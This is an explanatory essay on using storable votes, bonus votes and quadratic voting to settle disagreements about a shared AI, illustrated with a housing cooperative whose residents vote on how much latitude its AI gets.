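# Storable votes and quadratic voting for the many decisions of a shared AI

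## Why majority voting overrides intense minorities

Storable votes and quadratic voting both give every person the same fixed budget of votes or credits for a set of decisions, and let them spend more of it on some decisions than on others. Casella (2012), in *Storable Votes*, summarizes the idea as "vote more when you care more". Under storable votes, a person can save votes and cast several on a single decision, and each vote uses the same amount of the budget. Under quadratic voting, casting v votes on a decision uses v squared credits, so each further vote uses more credits than the last. Both schemes aim to let a minority sometimes win on the matters it cares about most.

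Economists devised these schemes for committees and electorates, but they may also suit a shared AI, meaning one AI system whose behaviour affects many people who disagree about what it should do. Developers already combine these people's views, though seldom openly. In the usual training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's outputs and the developer fits a single "reward model" to their judgments. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that when the judges disagree, this fitting aggregates their preferences in an opaque way. They want developers to borrow from social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions, and to ask openly whose views count and how to combine them.

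The simplest way to settle disputes about a shared AI is to vote. Many of these disputes come down to binary decisions, such as whether to adopt a new rule or keep the current one, and a system that stays in use for years will face a long run of them. Majority voting works well for choices between two options, but *Protecting Minorities in Large Binary Elections* (Casella, Ehrenberg and colleagues, 2010) identifies an important drawback, which is that the winning side has the wider support but not always the more intense. Intensity here means how much better off a person is if a decision goes their way than if it goes the other way, whether they are hoping for an improvement or dreading a loss.

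Kendall and Carey (1968), in *The “Intensity” Problem and Democratic Theory*, imagine two couples deciding over coffee how to spend the evening. Three of the four have only mild preferences, but the fourth is tired and cares a great deal. Robert Dahl had raised the general question of when an intense minority should prevail in 1956. According to Casella and Sanchez (2017) in *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences*, he believed it should be able to do so only if the minority really is intense and the majority really is indifferent. He thought no workable rule could arrange this, partly because nobody can observe intensities.

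Losing a single vote is not a serious grievance, since the losers may win the next one. But voting on more decisions does not help a systematic minority, a group that the same majority outnumbers on most decisions.

### One hundred people and three decisions

Suppose a housing cooperative of 100 residents shares an AI that helps run the building. Three proposals would give it more latitude. The repairs proposal would let it order repairs without asking a person first. The disputes proposal would let it settle quarrels over noise and laundry slots. The records proposal would let it keep and use a permanent record of what residents tell it. Sixty residents support all three proposals, and the other forty oppose all three. The two groups also differ on which proposal matters.

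| Decision | Value to each of the 60 | Value to each of the 40 | Total for the majority side | Total for the minority side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Repairs | 3 | 1 | 180 | 40 |
| 2. Disputes | 2 | 2 | 120 | 80 |
| 3. Records | 1 | 3 | 60 | 120 |

The values come from an example in *Minorities and Storable Votes* (Casella, Palfrey and Riezman, 2008), which has groups of 55 and 45. The version here adds the cooperative and its AI and changes the split to 60 to 40.

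Total welfare is the sum of everyone's intensities on the decisions that went their way. Majority voting passes all three proposals, so each majority member gets 3 + 2 + 1 = 6, each minority member gets 0, and total welfare is 60 × 6 = 360. If each decision instead went to the side whose members together value it more, the majority would still win repairs (180 against 40) and disputes (120 against 80), but the minority would win records (120 against 60). Total welfare would rise to 180 + 120 + 120 = 420, with each majority member getting 5 instead of 6 and each minority member getting 3 instead of 0.

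Is 360 a bad score? It helps to know what a coin would achieve. If a coin toss settled every decision, each side would expect half of what it has at stake, and total welfare would average 300. Casella and Sanchez use this floor to define the share of surplus, which is how much of the possible gain over random decisions a voting rule achieves:

share of surplus = (welfare under the rule − random welfare) / (best possible welfare − random welfare)

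For majority voting in the cooperative, that ratio is (360 − 300) / (420 − 300), or one half. Majority voting does worse in this example than in some real electorates. Casella and Sanchez used survey data to simulate votes on four California ballot proposals, and majority voting alone captured most of the surplus.

In their 2008 paper, Casella and colleagues object to the majority sweep on grounds of equity and efficiency. They argue that it is inequitable because the results would be the same if only the sixty could vote. To show that it is also inefficient, they consider residents who do not yet know which group they will belong to. Such a resident has a 60 percent chance of being in the majority, so on the records decision, passing the proposal is worth 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 to them and keeping the current rule is worth 0.4 × 3 = 1.2. Over all three decisions, the expected value is 3.6 under majority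 voting and 4.2 under the best allocation. These figures are the two welfare totals divided by 100, but they show why someone with no stake in either group would want the minority to win on records.

### Why not simply ask, or raise the bar?

Simply asking people to write down how strongly they feel is an unreliable way to add intensity to ballots, because they have every reason to exaggerate. *Equilibria and Group Welfare in Vote Trading Systems* (2024) notes that each person does best by claiming that every issue is of the utmost importance. A majority member who would honestly score the records proposal at 1 can write 10 without giving anything up. Score voting, in which people rate options on a scale, has this weakness. *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (2024) contrasts its points, which voters can assign without using anything up, with the credits of quadratic voting,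 which a person has to give up to express a strong view.

A higher threshold is no better. If the cooperative required a two-thirds majority to change any rule, sixty votes out of 100 would always fall short. The forty would win all three decisions, and total welfare would be 40 × 6 = 240, which is worse than tossing coins. The minority would win on records, as it should, but also on repairs, which it hardly cares about.

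The forty cannot win the records decision by swapping votes, even though the two groups have different priorities. The sixty already win everything, so the forty have nothing to offer them, and any swap that handed over the records decision would leave every majority member worse off. Casella and colleagues conclude from their own version of the example that an arrangement that lets such a minority win will not emerge by itself, so it has to be written into the rules.

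Giving each person a fixed budget of votes is one way to account for how much people care about each decision, without anyone having to find that out beforehand. It discourages exaggeration because votes used on a decision about records are no longer available for one about repairs. Everyone gets the same budget, so the minority has no privilege, and the majority can still outvote it on any decision it really wants to win.

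### When a budget has nothing to add

The case for budgets depends on a particular pattern of preferences, which a designer should check for before building anything. The cooperative has 1.5 majority members for every minority member, so the minority has the larger total stake in a decision only if each of its members values it more than 1.5 times as much as a majority member does. A minority member values records three times as much as a majority member does, disputes equally, and repairs one third as much, so the minority has the larger total stake only in records.

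When people don't differ in how strongly they feel, this problem disappears and majority voting is the right tool. If all 100 residents valued every decision at 2, the majority side would have 120 points at stake each time and the minority side 80. Majority voting would still yield 360 points, the highest possible total. Casella and colleagues analysed this case in 2010 for a simple form of storable votes in which everyone gets one extra vote. When the two sides differ in size but not in how strongly their members feel, everyone puts the extra vote on the contest that looks closest, the minority never wins, and the results are the same as under majority voting.

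The same holds if each group cares more about some decisions than others, but both agree on which ones matter. Suppose the forty also value repairs, disputes and records at 3, 2 and 1. The majority side then leads by 180 to 120, 120 to 80 and 60 to 40, and should again win all three. This requires the groups' values to match, not just their rankings. A minority that put 5 on repairs and half a point on each of the others would share the majority's ranking but hold 200 points on repairs against 180. Even then, a budget might not help the minority much, since both groups would spend on the same decision and the larger group has more to spend.

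A budget can still alter a result in these cases. *Democracy for Polarized Committees* (Casella, Laslier and Macé, 2017) describes voting with budgets in a divided committee as a game of hide-and-seek, in which the minority concentrates its votes on a few issues and the majority has to guess which. The minority can sometimes win this way whether or not it cares more than the majority. If it won one decision when everybody's values were 2, total welfare would fall from 360 to 320. That would be an inefficient minority victory, meaning one that leaves the group as a whole worse off. In such settings a budget can at best leave total welfare unchanged, though some people may still want one for fairness.

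If everyone habitually spreads their votes evenly over the decisions, the results are also the same as under majority voting, no matter how many votes each person gets.

When an AI has a very large number of users, it also matters whether a minority's members share the same priorities. In the example, all forty minority members care most about records. Suppose instead that they all opposed the proposals but their priorities were scattered at random, as were the majority's. In a small group, the minority could still by chance have the larger stake in some decision. In a very large one, the average intensity would be about the same on both sides, so the bigger side would have more at stake every time. Casella and colleagues accepted in 2008 that, in very large populations, efficiency justifies protecting only minorities whose members feel strongly about the same things. For a shared AI, this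 probably favours groups with a common reason to care, such as a faith, a disability or a line of work, over people who merely happen to lose often.

### Comparing one person's stakes with another's

All the totals so far add one person's points to another's. That makes sense only if a point means the same for both, and many economists have denied that anyone could know this, since people can look into their own minds but not into anyone else's. *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?* (List, 2002) quotes Lionel Robbins's classic 1932 statement: "There is no way of comparing the satisfactions of two different people."

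Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, separates comparisons of levels (is Anna better off than Ben?) from comparisons of differences (would Anna gain more from this change than Ben would?). Adding up welfare takes only the second kind. The cooperative needs to know whether a step of one point is as large for its minority members as for its majority members, but not which group is happier.

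Suppose one minority point is worth k majority points. The minority's stake in records is then 120k against the majority's 60, so the minority should win that decision if k is above 0.5. It should also win disputes if k is above 1.5, and repairs if k is above 4.5. The conclusion that the minority should win only records therefore holds for k between 0.5 and 1.5, but not for the much larger differences that sceptics have in mind. List cites William Stanley Jevons, who thought that one mind might, for all we know, be a thousand times more susceptible than another, and that we could never detect the difference if the ratio were the same in every respect.

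Vote budgets also can't show how much a resident cares compared with a neighbour. If all three of a resident's values were a thousand times larger, the resident would still want to divide a fixed budget in the same way. The budget can show only how much the resident cares about one issue compared with another, such as records compared with repairs. The scheme therefore treats every person's budget as equal. Researchers do much the same when they measure welfare. Casella and Sanchez had each respondent divide 100 points among the proposals, an approach known as relative utilitarianism. Likewise, everybody's values in the example add up to 6.

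List offers a reason to think that such a convention need not be arbitrary by comparing the problem with translation. Following the philosopher W. V. Quine, he grants that a speaker's behaviour never fully settles what the speaker's words mean, yet people can translate because they rely on long-standing conventions. Evidence about choices, facial expressions or even brain activity likewise fails to settle how one person's gain compares with another's. We can make the comparison by giving moral significance to certain states of affairs, or by assuming a fixed link between utility and something observable. Equal budgets are a similar convention, a decision to count each person's concerns, taken together, the same as anyone else's.

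Harsanyi is less worried. He argues that we will make mistakes about other people, especially those from very different backgrounds, but that a judgment can be meaningful even if it may be wrong. He thinks philosophers have greatly exaggerated the difficulty of judging how others experience the ordinary pleasures and calamities of life. His hard case is a group that claims to get intense enjoyment from an esoteric kind of abstract art, where an outsider may be unable to tell real delight from self-deception. Some disputes about what an AI may say or depict could be closer to the abstract art case than to the ordinary ones.

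Someone who still rejects all such comparisons has to give up the claim that 420 is better than 360. Moving from 360 to 420 takes one point from each of sixty people and gives three points to each of forty, and without a common scale no one can say whether the gains outweigh the losses. The complaint about equity still holds, because one can see without measuring anybody's feelings that the forty lose every time.

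Equal scales ignore how much each resident depends on the AI. A resident who is away for most of the year gets 6 points, the same as one who depends on it every day. The points are also relative to what else is on the ballot, a limitation that Casella and Sanchez acknowledge for their four proposals. Suppose the cooperative dropped the records decision and everyone spread their 6 points over the other two in the same proportions as before. Majority members would put 3.6 on repairs and 2.4 on disputes, and minority members would put 2 and 4. The minority would now have the larger stake in the disputes decision, 160 points against 144, although no resident had changed their mind about it.

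## Choosing which AI decisions to vote on and who votes

Dropping the records decision from the cooperative's ballot changed which side had more at stake in the disputes decision. The designer therefore has to think about what goes on the ballot before choosing a voting rule, starting with how much to decide in a single vote.

### Single actions, classes of cases or standing rules

The cooperative could vote on a single action (may the AI send a plumber to flat 12 today?), on a class of cases (may it order plumbing repairs that cost less than 300 euros?) or on a standing rule (may it order repairs without asking?). Suppose the AI handles 40 requests a day. This figure and the others below are invented, but the rows differ so much that more accurate figures would hardly change the comparison.

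| What residents vote on | Votes a year | Minutes per vote | Hours a year for each resident | What the residents lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single actions | 14,600 | 1 | 243 | Speed, since a burst pipe can't wait for a ballot |
| Classes of cases | 20 | 10 | 3.3 | The chance to treat an odd case differently |
| Standing rules | 3 | 20 | 1 | The chance to treat whole classes differently |

Even the lower rows may require too much participation. Grandi (2018), in *Agent-Mediated Social Choice*, reports that when Madrid invited its citizens to vote online on renovation projects for one of its main squares, only 8 percent of those eligible took part. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, examine at which stages of building and running an AI system the public could have a say. They consider complex collective procedures typically infeasible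 while the system is running, so people would have to agree in advance on more abstract principles for the system to apply.

Voting on broad rules saves time but can hide disagreements that separate votes would reveal. Suppose the records proposal covers records of personal matters and records of faults in the building. Majority members value the first at 0.3 points and the second at 0.7, while minority members value them at 2.7 and 0.3. The minority has the larger total stake in personal records, 108 points to 18, and the majority has the larger stake in building records, 42 points to 12. A single vote on both can yield at most 120 points. Two separate votes can yield 150, which raises the best possible total for the whole ballot from 420 to 450.

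It makes sense to start with fairly broad classes and split one only when different sides ought to win the parts. Splitting the repairs proposal into plumbing and wiring would achieve nothing if the majority had the larger stake in both. A natural way to split a class is by how the AI is used. Bachmann and colleagues argue that each use of a general-purpose system needs its own authorisation, because the same people may feel quite differently about different uses. Whoever defines the classes can bundle or split proposals to help one side, a form of manipulation known as agenda control.

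### What makes a decision fit for a vote

In the model Casella and Sanchez use, voters face several unrelated proposals at the same time, and each proposal either passes or fails. Each voter attaches a value to winning each proposal and wants to maximize the total value of the ones they win. Many questions about an AI's behaviour don't fit this model.

Voters can gain by voting for an option they like less when there are three or more options, but not when there are two. Suppose residents are choosing how long the AI should keep their messages. A resident who wants no storage at all, but expects a close race between one month and forever, does better to vote for one month. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that any rule for choosing among three or more options will sometimes reward this kind of misreporting, unless the rule lets one person dictate the result. Casella and Sanchez point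 out that the theorem does not apply to their two-option votes. Their voters still have to work out which decisions to use their votes on, but they have no reason to vote against the side they prefer. For a number such as a storage period, Bachmann and colleagues suggest procedures that use the median. If everyone names a period and the middle answer wins, a resident who wants one year gains nothing by asking for ten.

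**A defined status quo.** Intensity is how much a voter prefers one outcome to the other, so voters have to know both. Suppose the residents vote on whether to accept a new version of the AI, and the supplier is about to withdraw the old one. A "no" might lead to a different supplier or to having no AI, and two people who vote "no" may be hoping for different things. The ballot should state what will happen if the proposal fails.

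**Values that do not depend on the other decisions.** Some residents may want the AI to settle quarrels only if it keeps no records. Suppose 34 people want it to do both, 33 want it to settle quarrels without keeping records, and 33 want it to keep records but stay out of quarrels. The last two groups think doing both would be the worst result. If people vote for each part of their favourite combination, both proposals pass by 67 to 33, and two thirds of the building gets the outcome it likes least. A larger budget of votes wouldn't help, because residents can't express a preference about the pair by voting on each proposal separately. They could vote on the second proposal after learning the result of the first, but then the order matters, because whichever proposal passes first, 66 people will vote against the other.

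The mathematical results on storable votes that Casella and Sanchez summarize also assume that a person's view of one proposal doesn't help predict their view of the next. This assumption is false for the cooperative, where the same sixty people support every proposal. Its members can still use a vote budget, but the general proof doesn't guarantee them a welfare gain.

### What to keep off the ballot

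Some questions, such as whether the boiler is safe, have a right answer that doesn't depend on how strongly anyone feels. Voting on them under a scheme that favors people who care more would give extra weight to the most frightened or stubborn residents. The residents can vote on how much risk to accept, but an inspector should measure the risk.

Decisions that affect basic rights are harder to settle by vote. Suppose a neighbour proposes that the AI tell the whole building about one resident's illness. The ill resident cares about nothing else on the ballot, so all 6 of her points count against the proposal. The other 99 residents are mildly curious and value the news at a tenth of a point each. The proposal then has 9.9 points in favour and 6 against, so even a scheme that perfectly maximised total welfare would pass it. If she should win anyway, the justification has to be something other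 than total welfare.

People who must use part of their vote budget every year to defend a basic right have less influence than their neighbours over everything else. Giving way on one decision to gain on another is reasonable for laundry slots, but less so when the loss is permanent or too serious for any later win to make up for.

Constitutional democracies usually deal with this by letting judges protect certain rights against the majority. The legal scholar John Hart Ely gave American liberals an influential argument that judges do this better than legislatures. Doerfler and Moyn (2022), in *The Ghost of John Hart Ely*, find little historical and no theoretical support for this view. *Five to Four* (2014), an article in the *Yale Law Journal*, points out that judges also decide questions of rights by majority vote, often a bare majority, and doubts that the usual defences of majority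 decision apply to courts.

Supporters of quadratic voting raise a further objection. In *Voting Squared*, Posner and Weyl (2015) list judicially protected rights among the remedies for majority tyranny that "badly misfire", and they want voters to express intensity directly. For example, a minority with strong feelings could have won gay marriage by buying extra votes at quadratic prices. *My thoughts on quadratic voting and politics as education* (2015), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, mentions this example but disagrees with the aim behind it, arguing that politics should encourage more reasonable preferences and build a lasting consensus, which takes more than an accurate count of what people want today. On that view, it is a drawback if a minority has to win the same protection again at every vote.

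The records decision shows how a rule that keeps a proposal off the ballot can raise or lower welfare. If the cooperative had a rule against permanent records of what residents say, the proposal would never reach a vote. The majority would win the other two decisions, and total welfare would be 420, the highest possible, without any vote budget. But if the values were reversed, so that each majority member valued records at 3 and each minority member at 1, the same rule would block a proposal with 180 points in favour and 40 against.

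Unlike a country with a constitution, a shared AI may have no court, so the developer would often both write the list of protected matters and interpret it. Judges usually have to give reasons, and the losing side can often appeal, but a company may offer neither. Keeping matters off the ballot would then give more power to the small group that already makes most of the choices. Bachmann and colleagues similarly warn that in technical decisions, developers can easily cite feasibility as a reason to disregard public opinion altogether.

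This is a reason to write a short list of protections before the first vote and to have someone other than the developer interpret it. The list should cover losses that winning later votes could not make up for, such as exposure of medical secrets. The voting rules should also stay off the ordinary ballot, since a group that wins once could otherwise cut everyone else's vote budget. Bachmann and colleagues would still have such questions answered democratically, for instance by a deliberative council with expert advice.

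### Who gets a budget

The obvious voters are the people the AI affects. In the cooperative that means the residents, but the AI might also affect visitors by recording what they say, or plumbers by deciding which of them gets work. Bachmann and colleagues count everyone affected as a stakeholder, including the general public where relevant, and leave open how to identify these people and how much weight each should have. They question whether equal treatment is always right, because an AI may affect some people far more than others. Unequal budgets would answer that concern, but someone would then have to measure how much each person depends on the AI, and everyone would have a reason to overstate their own dependence.

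Like a budget of votes, low turnout gives more weight to some extent to people who care more, since people who care less are less likely to vote when voting takes effort. Casella and Sanchez note that the result is biased if voting takes more effort for one side than for the other. If the residents who object to the AI also find its voting app hardest to use, they may be mistaken for people who don't care when they don't vote.

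Grandi proposes giving each citizen a "voting avatar", a software agent that votes on their behalf, so that people can vote often with little effort. In his example, a woman called Sylvia can ignore the day's political agenda because her avatar has already studied the issues. It learns from the votes she casts herself each month, from her emails and social media, and from conversations with her after it makes a mistake. Once, it suggests voting against extra visas for refugees, based on dubious sources she had looked at out of curiosity, and she spends five minutes correcting it.

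With proxies like these, even votes on single actions might become practical. But Grandi's article is a proposal, and he lists several unsolved problems, including how to represent a person's views, how to explain the proxy's votes to that person, and how to stop vote buyers from exploiting the data. A vote budget would make the proxy's task harder, because it would have to learn how much Sylvia cares about each issue as well as which side she is on. Mistakes may also not cancel out, since a hundred proxies running on the same model could all misjudge an issue in the same direction. The cooperative has a more awkward problem, because a good proxy needs a detailed record of what its owner says, and forty of the residents object to such a record.

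### A parliament of moral theories

The voters could also be moral theories. In *Moral uncertainty*, Bostrom (2009) suggests that someone who doesn't know which moral theory is correct imagine a parliament where each theory has delegates in proportion to the probability the person gives it, and the delegates bargain and vote. In his example, a person gives 90 percent to egoism and 10 percent to total utilitarianism, which seeks the largest sum of happiness. The parliament would mostly choose selfish actions but would give way on what utilitarians find most important, so the person might donate part of their income to reducing existential risks and otherwise live selfishly.

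Under ordinary majority voting, the ten utilitarian delegates, like the forty residents, would have nothing to bargain with. Bostrom therefore has the delegates act as if each option's chance of winning equalled its share of the votes, which makes ten votes out of a hundred worth bargaining for, although the option with the most votes always wins. Newberry and Ord (2021) develop the idea in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* and admit that delegates in a real parliament would see through the deception, at least over time.

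A vote budget could give the weaker theory a similar result without bargaining or deception. Suppose the parliament faces ten decisions and each of its 100 delegates has ten votes to spread across them. The egoists have 900 votes in total and the utilitarians have 100. If the egoists cast 90 votes on every decision and the utilitarians put all 100 on the one they care about most, the utilitarians win it by 100 to 90 and lose the other nine. In general, a theory with a share *p* of the delegates can win one of *K* decisions in this way if *pK* is greater than 1 − *p*. A theory with 10 percent of the delegates therefore needs at least ten decisions, because with nine it only ties.

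The egoists could still block this by moving 11 more votes to the decision, and they probably would if they expected the attack and cared about the decision. The weaker theory is most likely to win when the decision matters little under the stronger one, which is roughly when Bostrom wants it to win. In *An Experimental Study of Storable Votes*, Casella, Gelman and Palfrey describe the same effect among human voters, who become more likely to win the decisions they value more.

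Newberry and Ord also face the problem of how much each vote should settle. A person could convene the parliament for one meal, for dinners in general, or for every choice of a lifetime. If the parliament treats each small decision separately, delegates can't concede a trivial matter today in return for winning an important one later, even when the trade would leave every theory better off. If it settles everything at once, the decision becomes too complex to be practical. A voting budget that carries over from one decision to the next can allow such trades without settling everything at once, provided the delegates have some idea of which decisions are coming.

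Bargaining can find compromises that a vote budget can't. Newberry and Ord describe Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She gives a 40 percent probability to a theory on which only human welfare counts, 30 percent to one that includes vertebrates, 10 percent to one that includes all animals and 20 percent to a ban on pork. Her most probable theory favours the pie, and the linguine is the dish most likely to be permissible, at 50 percent. Newberry and Ord think her delegates would probably settle on the curry, which few of them would put first but none strongly opposes. A yes-or-no vote on the pie couldn't reach that compromise unless someone also put the curry on the ballot.

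Another drawback of using a parliament of theories for a shared AI is that someone must set each theory's probability. Kira can use her own beliefs, but 100 residents will not agree on how likely utilitarianism is to be true, and whoever picks the probability decides how many delegates utilitarianism gets. Theories may be more useful as extra voters for those who cannot vote themselves, such as animals.

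### Weighting people's interests without a vote

A designer could also skip voting and have the AI maximise a weighted sum of everyone's utilities, with fixed weights. If the cooperative's AI knew the residents' values and weighted them equally, it would reach the best total of 420. A theorem of Harsanyi's supports this approach when the principals, the people the AI acts for, all hold the same beliefs about what will happen. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy would be better for one principal without being worse for another. Under shared beliefs, every such policy maximises some weighted sum with fixed weights.

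*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) shows that this fails when the principals' beliefs differ. In its example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90 percent sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 percent sure it will be green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each of them gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to whoever guessed the colour correctly, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer the second policy.

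No fixed weights can produce that policy. If Alice's utility has weight *r* and Bob's has 1 − *r*, giving her the whole cake scores 30*r*, giving it to him scores 30(1 − *r*), and halving it scores 20 for any *r*. Whatever the cake's colour, the robot will give it all to Alice if *r* is above two thirds, give it all to Bob if *r* is below one third, and halve it in between. Critch and Russell prove that the weights must shift instead. The robot multiplies each person's starting weight by the probability that person assigned to what the robot has since observed. If Alice and Bob start at one half each and the cake is red, her weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and his becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. She now has nine tenths of the total weight, which is above two thirds, so she gets the whole cake.

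Over many decisions, such weights could become extremely unequal. Suppose the cooperative's two groups disagree about how well the AI will manage repairs, and each month's results are twice as likely on the majority's forecast as on the minority's. If every resident starts with the same weight, after ten months a majority member counts for 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as much as a minority member. Everyone might have accepted this at the start, when both groups trusted their own forecasts, but the forty in the minority would be unlikely to accept it now. A resident's vote budget, by contrast, isn't reduced when their predictions turn out to be wrong.

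The weighted sum also requires the AI to know everyone's utilities, which again gives people an incentive to exaggerate. Critch and Russell also assume that the principals choose a policy at the outset and then let the AI carry it out. They leave for future work the case in which the principals keep some control afterwards, as people would if they voted on the AI's behaviour every year.

A ballot can still capture some of the gain from betting if its proposals include conditions. The cooperative could vote to let the AI order repairs, with that permission ending if the annual bill rises by more than 5 percent. Residents who expect savings would think they were giving up little, and those who expect waste would think the old rule was likely to return.

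## Storable votes: the rules and how to spend the votes

Once the cooperative has settled what goes on the ballot, it needs rules for spending votes on it. Casella first set out storable votes in a 2005 article, for committees that meet regularly and vote on one yes-or-no proposal each time. Her example was the Governing Council of the European Central Bank, deciding each month whether to change interest rates. The rules are short:

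1. At every meeting, each member receives one new vote.
2. Members can cast any number of the votes they hold, including none, and keep the rest. Someone who casts none at the first meeting can cast up to two at the second.
3. The side with more votes wins. If the votes are tied, the preferences of members who cast no votes count, and a coin toss settles any tie that remains.
4. Nobody can borrow votes from future meetings. Among other things, this stops current members from using up their successors' influence.

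Cumulative voting is the closest system to storable votes in actual use. It lets people electing several representatives give more than one of their votes to the same candidate. Casella and colleagues mention in their 2006 paper that Illinois elected its lower house this way until 1980, but they know of no institution that has used storable votes themselves.

### How many votes to cast

The logic is easiest to see with two members and two meetings. Suppose each member's intensity on a decision is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the two are as likely to agree as to disagree. A member who casts more votes than the other always wins. One who casts the same number wins three times in four, because the two agree half the time and a coin flip decides the rest. One who casts fewer wins only the half of the time that the two agree.

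Whatever the other member does, casting a vote at the first meeting therefore raises a member's chance of winning there by 25 percentage points and lowers their chance at the second meeting by the same amount. The vote is worth casting if the first decision matters more to the member than an average one, which here means an intensity above 0.5. If both members follow this rule, each wins the first decision with probability 7/8 when they care a lot about it and 5/8 when they care little, instead of 3/4 in both cases. They win as often as before, but more of their wins come on decisions they value.

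The 0.5 in this example is a cut-point, an intensity at which a voter switches from one number of votes to the next. Casella proves that the general game has an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no voter could do better by changing only their own, and that every equilibrium strategy consists of such cut-points. A voter in a given position never casts fewer votes on a decision they value more, because an extra vote can't reduce the chance of winning, and any increase in that chance is worth more when more is at stake.

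Casella and colleagues (2006) calculated cut-points, the intensities of preference at which a voter should spend more votes, for a version in which everyone has a regular vote on each decision and starts with a stock of extra votes. With six voters, two decisions, two extra votes per voter and intensities from 0 to 100, a voter at the first decision should cast only the regular vote below 45, add one extra vote between 45 and 55, and add both above 55.

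The exact cut-points are hard to find because they depend on how many votes everyone has left and on decisions nobody has seen yet, but approximate ones may be enough. A voter with *k* votes could divide the intensity scale into *k* + 1 equal bands, casting no votes in the lowest band and all *k* in the highest. Casella shows that if two voters both follow this rule, they do better than under ordinary voting. Laboratory subjects also cast more votes when they cared more, though mostly not at the calculated cut-points.

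Members could also shift influence between meetings by trading votes. With two members and two meetings, trading gives the same results as storing. With three members, two can trade votes and settle both decisions, leaving the third with no say in either. A member can store votes without a partner, and when one member holds back votes, both of the others gain influence.

### Why free votes end up on one decision

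A shared AI may have thousands of voters, and they may vote on several decisions at once. A voter then saves votes by using fewer on one decision to have more for another. The best way to divide them depends on the pivot probability, the chance that one more vote changes the outcome of a decision.

Suppose 10,000 people vote on three proposals, and each person is equally likely to support or oppose each one. The margin will typically be around 100 votes. A single vote raises a person's chance of getting the result they want by about 0.4 percentage points. A second and a third vote on the same decision each add almost exactly as much, because a margin of three votes is about as likely as a margin of one.

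If one of these voters has three free votes and values the three decisions at 3, 2 and 1, casting one vote on each yields about 0.004 × (3 + 2 + 1) = 0.024 points. Casting all three on the most valued decision yields about 0.004 × (3 + 3 + 3) = 0.036 points. Every vote uses the same amount of the budget and has about the same effect, so if one vote is best spent on a decision, all of them are. This reasoning can fail in a small committee, where a second vote is wasted if the first was enough to win.

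In *A simple scheme to improve the efficiency of referenda*, Casella and Gelman (2008) study large electorates where each voter has one regular vote on each of *k* decisions, with *k* greater than two, plus *k* − 1 bonus votes to place freely, each worth as much as a regular vote. They prove that if feelings about all the decisions are similarly distributed, then in the only equilibrium where voters respond to how much they care, everyone puts all their bonus votes on the decision they care about most. This can also happen when each bonus vote is worth only 1/*k* of a regular vote.

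There is an exception, which an anonymous referee pointed out to Casella and Gelman. With *k* bonus votes worth 1/*k* each, a person who puts them all on one decision casts exactly two votes there and one on each of the others. If everyone else does this, the margins are always whole numbers, and a single fractional vote is enough to turn a tie into a win. Someone may then do better by putting one bonus vote on each decision.

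Several bonus votes would complicate the ballot and often have the same effect as one larger vote. Casella and Gelman therefore chose a simpler design, in which each person has one regular vote to cast on each decision and a single bonus vote to add to any decision. *Storable Votes and Quadratic Voting* (Casella and Sanchez, 2019) recommends the same design for large elections.

If the decisions arouse similarly strong feelings overall, voters should place the bonus vote on the decision they value most. If one decision arouses much stronger feelings, it will attract many bonus votes, and each vote there will be slightly less likely to change the result. In one of Casella and Gelman's examples with two decisions, a voter should therefore choose the one that arouses weaker feelings if it matters to them at least 0.89 times as much as the other. Voters don't need to work this out, because the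 scheme still beats majority voting if everyone picks their most valued decision, as long as the bonus vote doesn't count for too much.

### The bonus vote in the cooperative

Suppose the cooperative gives every resident one regular vote on each issue (repairs, disputes and records), plus one bonus vote of equal weight. If the residents vote sincerely, the sixty put their bonus votes on repairs and the forty put theirs on records.

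| Decision | Majority's votes | Minority's votes | Winner | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Repairs | 60 + 60 = 120 | 40 | Majority | 180 |
| 2. Disputes | 60 | 40 | Majority | 120 |
| 3. Records | 60 | 40 + 40 = 80 | Minority | 120 |

The minority wins the vote on records by 80 to 60, and total welfare rises from 360 under majority voting to 420, the highest possible. A majority that anticipated this could move some of its bonus votes to records, but nobody does so in this example.

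The minority also needs more than a third of the residents to win, because with *m* members it casts 2*m* votes on records against 100 − *m*. With 34 members it would win 68 to 66, and with 33 it would lose 67 to 66. But a minority that values records three times as much as the majority does has the larger total stake once it exceeds a quarter of the residents, so groups of 26 to 33 would lose a decision they ought to win.

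A heavier bonus vote would help the minority. If the bonus vote counts as *w* regular votes, the minority wins the vote on records when it has more than 100/(2 + *w*) members. At a weight of 2, the threshold is 25, which is the right threshold for these values. At a weight of one half, it is 40, and the cooperative's minority would only tie, at 60 votes to 60.

### When the bonus vote raises welfare

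The heavier the bonus vote, the more it disturbs all the other results. It gives a person more influence over their most valued decision, but everyone else's bonus votes make that person's regular votes less likely to matter. Casella and Gelman first weigh these effects in a large electorate where people are equally likely to be on either side of each proposal and neither side feels more strongly on average. They compare how much the bonus vote and majority voting each improve on random decisions:

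improvement with bonus vote / improvement with majority voting = (*ka* + *wh*) / (*a*√(*k*² + *kw*² + 2*kw*))

Here *k* is the number of decisions, *w* is the bonus vote's weight, *a* is a voter's average intensity and *h* is the expected intensity of a voter's most valued decision. The numerator adds the bonus vote's value to that of the regular votes. The denominator grows with *w* because bonus votes make the totals vary more, which makes any one vote less likely to decide the outcome. With three decisions, a weight of 1 and intensities spread evenly between 0 and 1, *a* is 0.5 and *h* is 0.75. The ratio is about 1.06, so the gain over random decisions is about 6 percent larger with the bonus vote than with majority voting.

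For intensities spread evenly in this way, the best weight for the bonus vote is always 1, and the best number of decisions is three. The advantage falls to 5 percent with five decisions and 1 percent with fifty, because a voter can mark only one priority with a single bonus vote. A designer with fifty AI decisions would do better to group them into small ballots, each with its own bonus vote.

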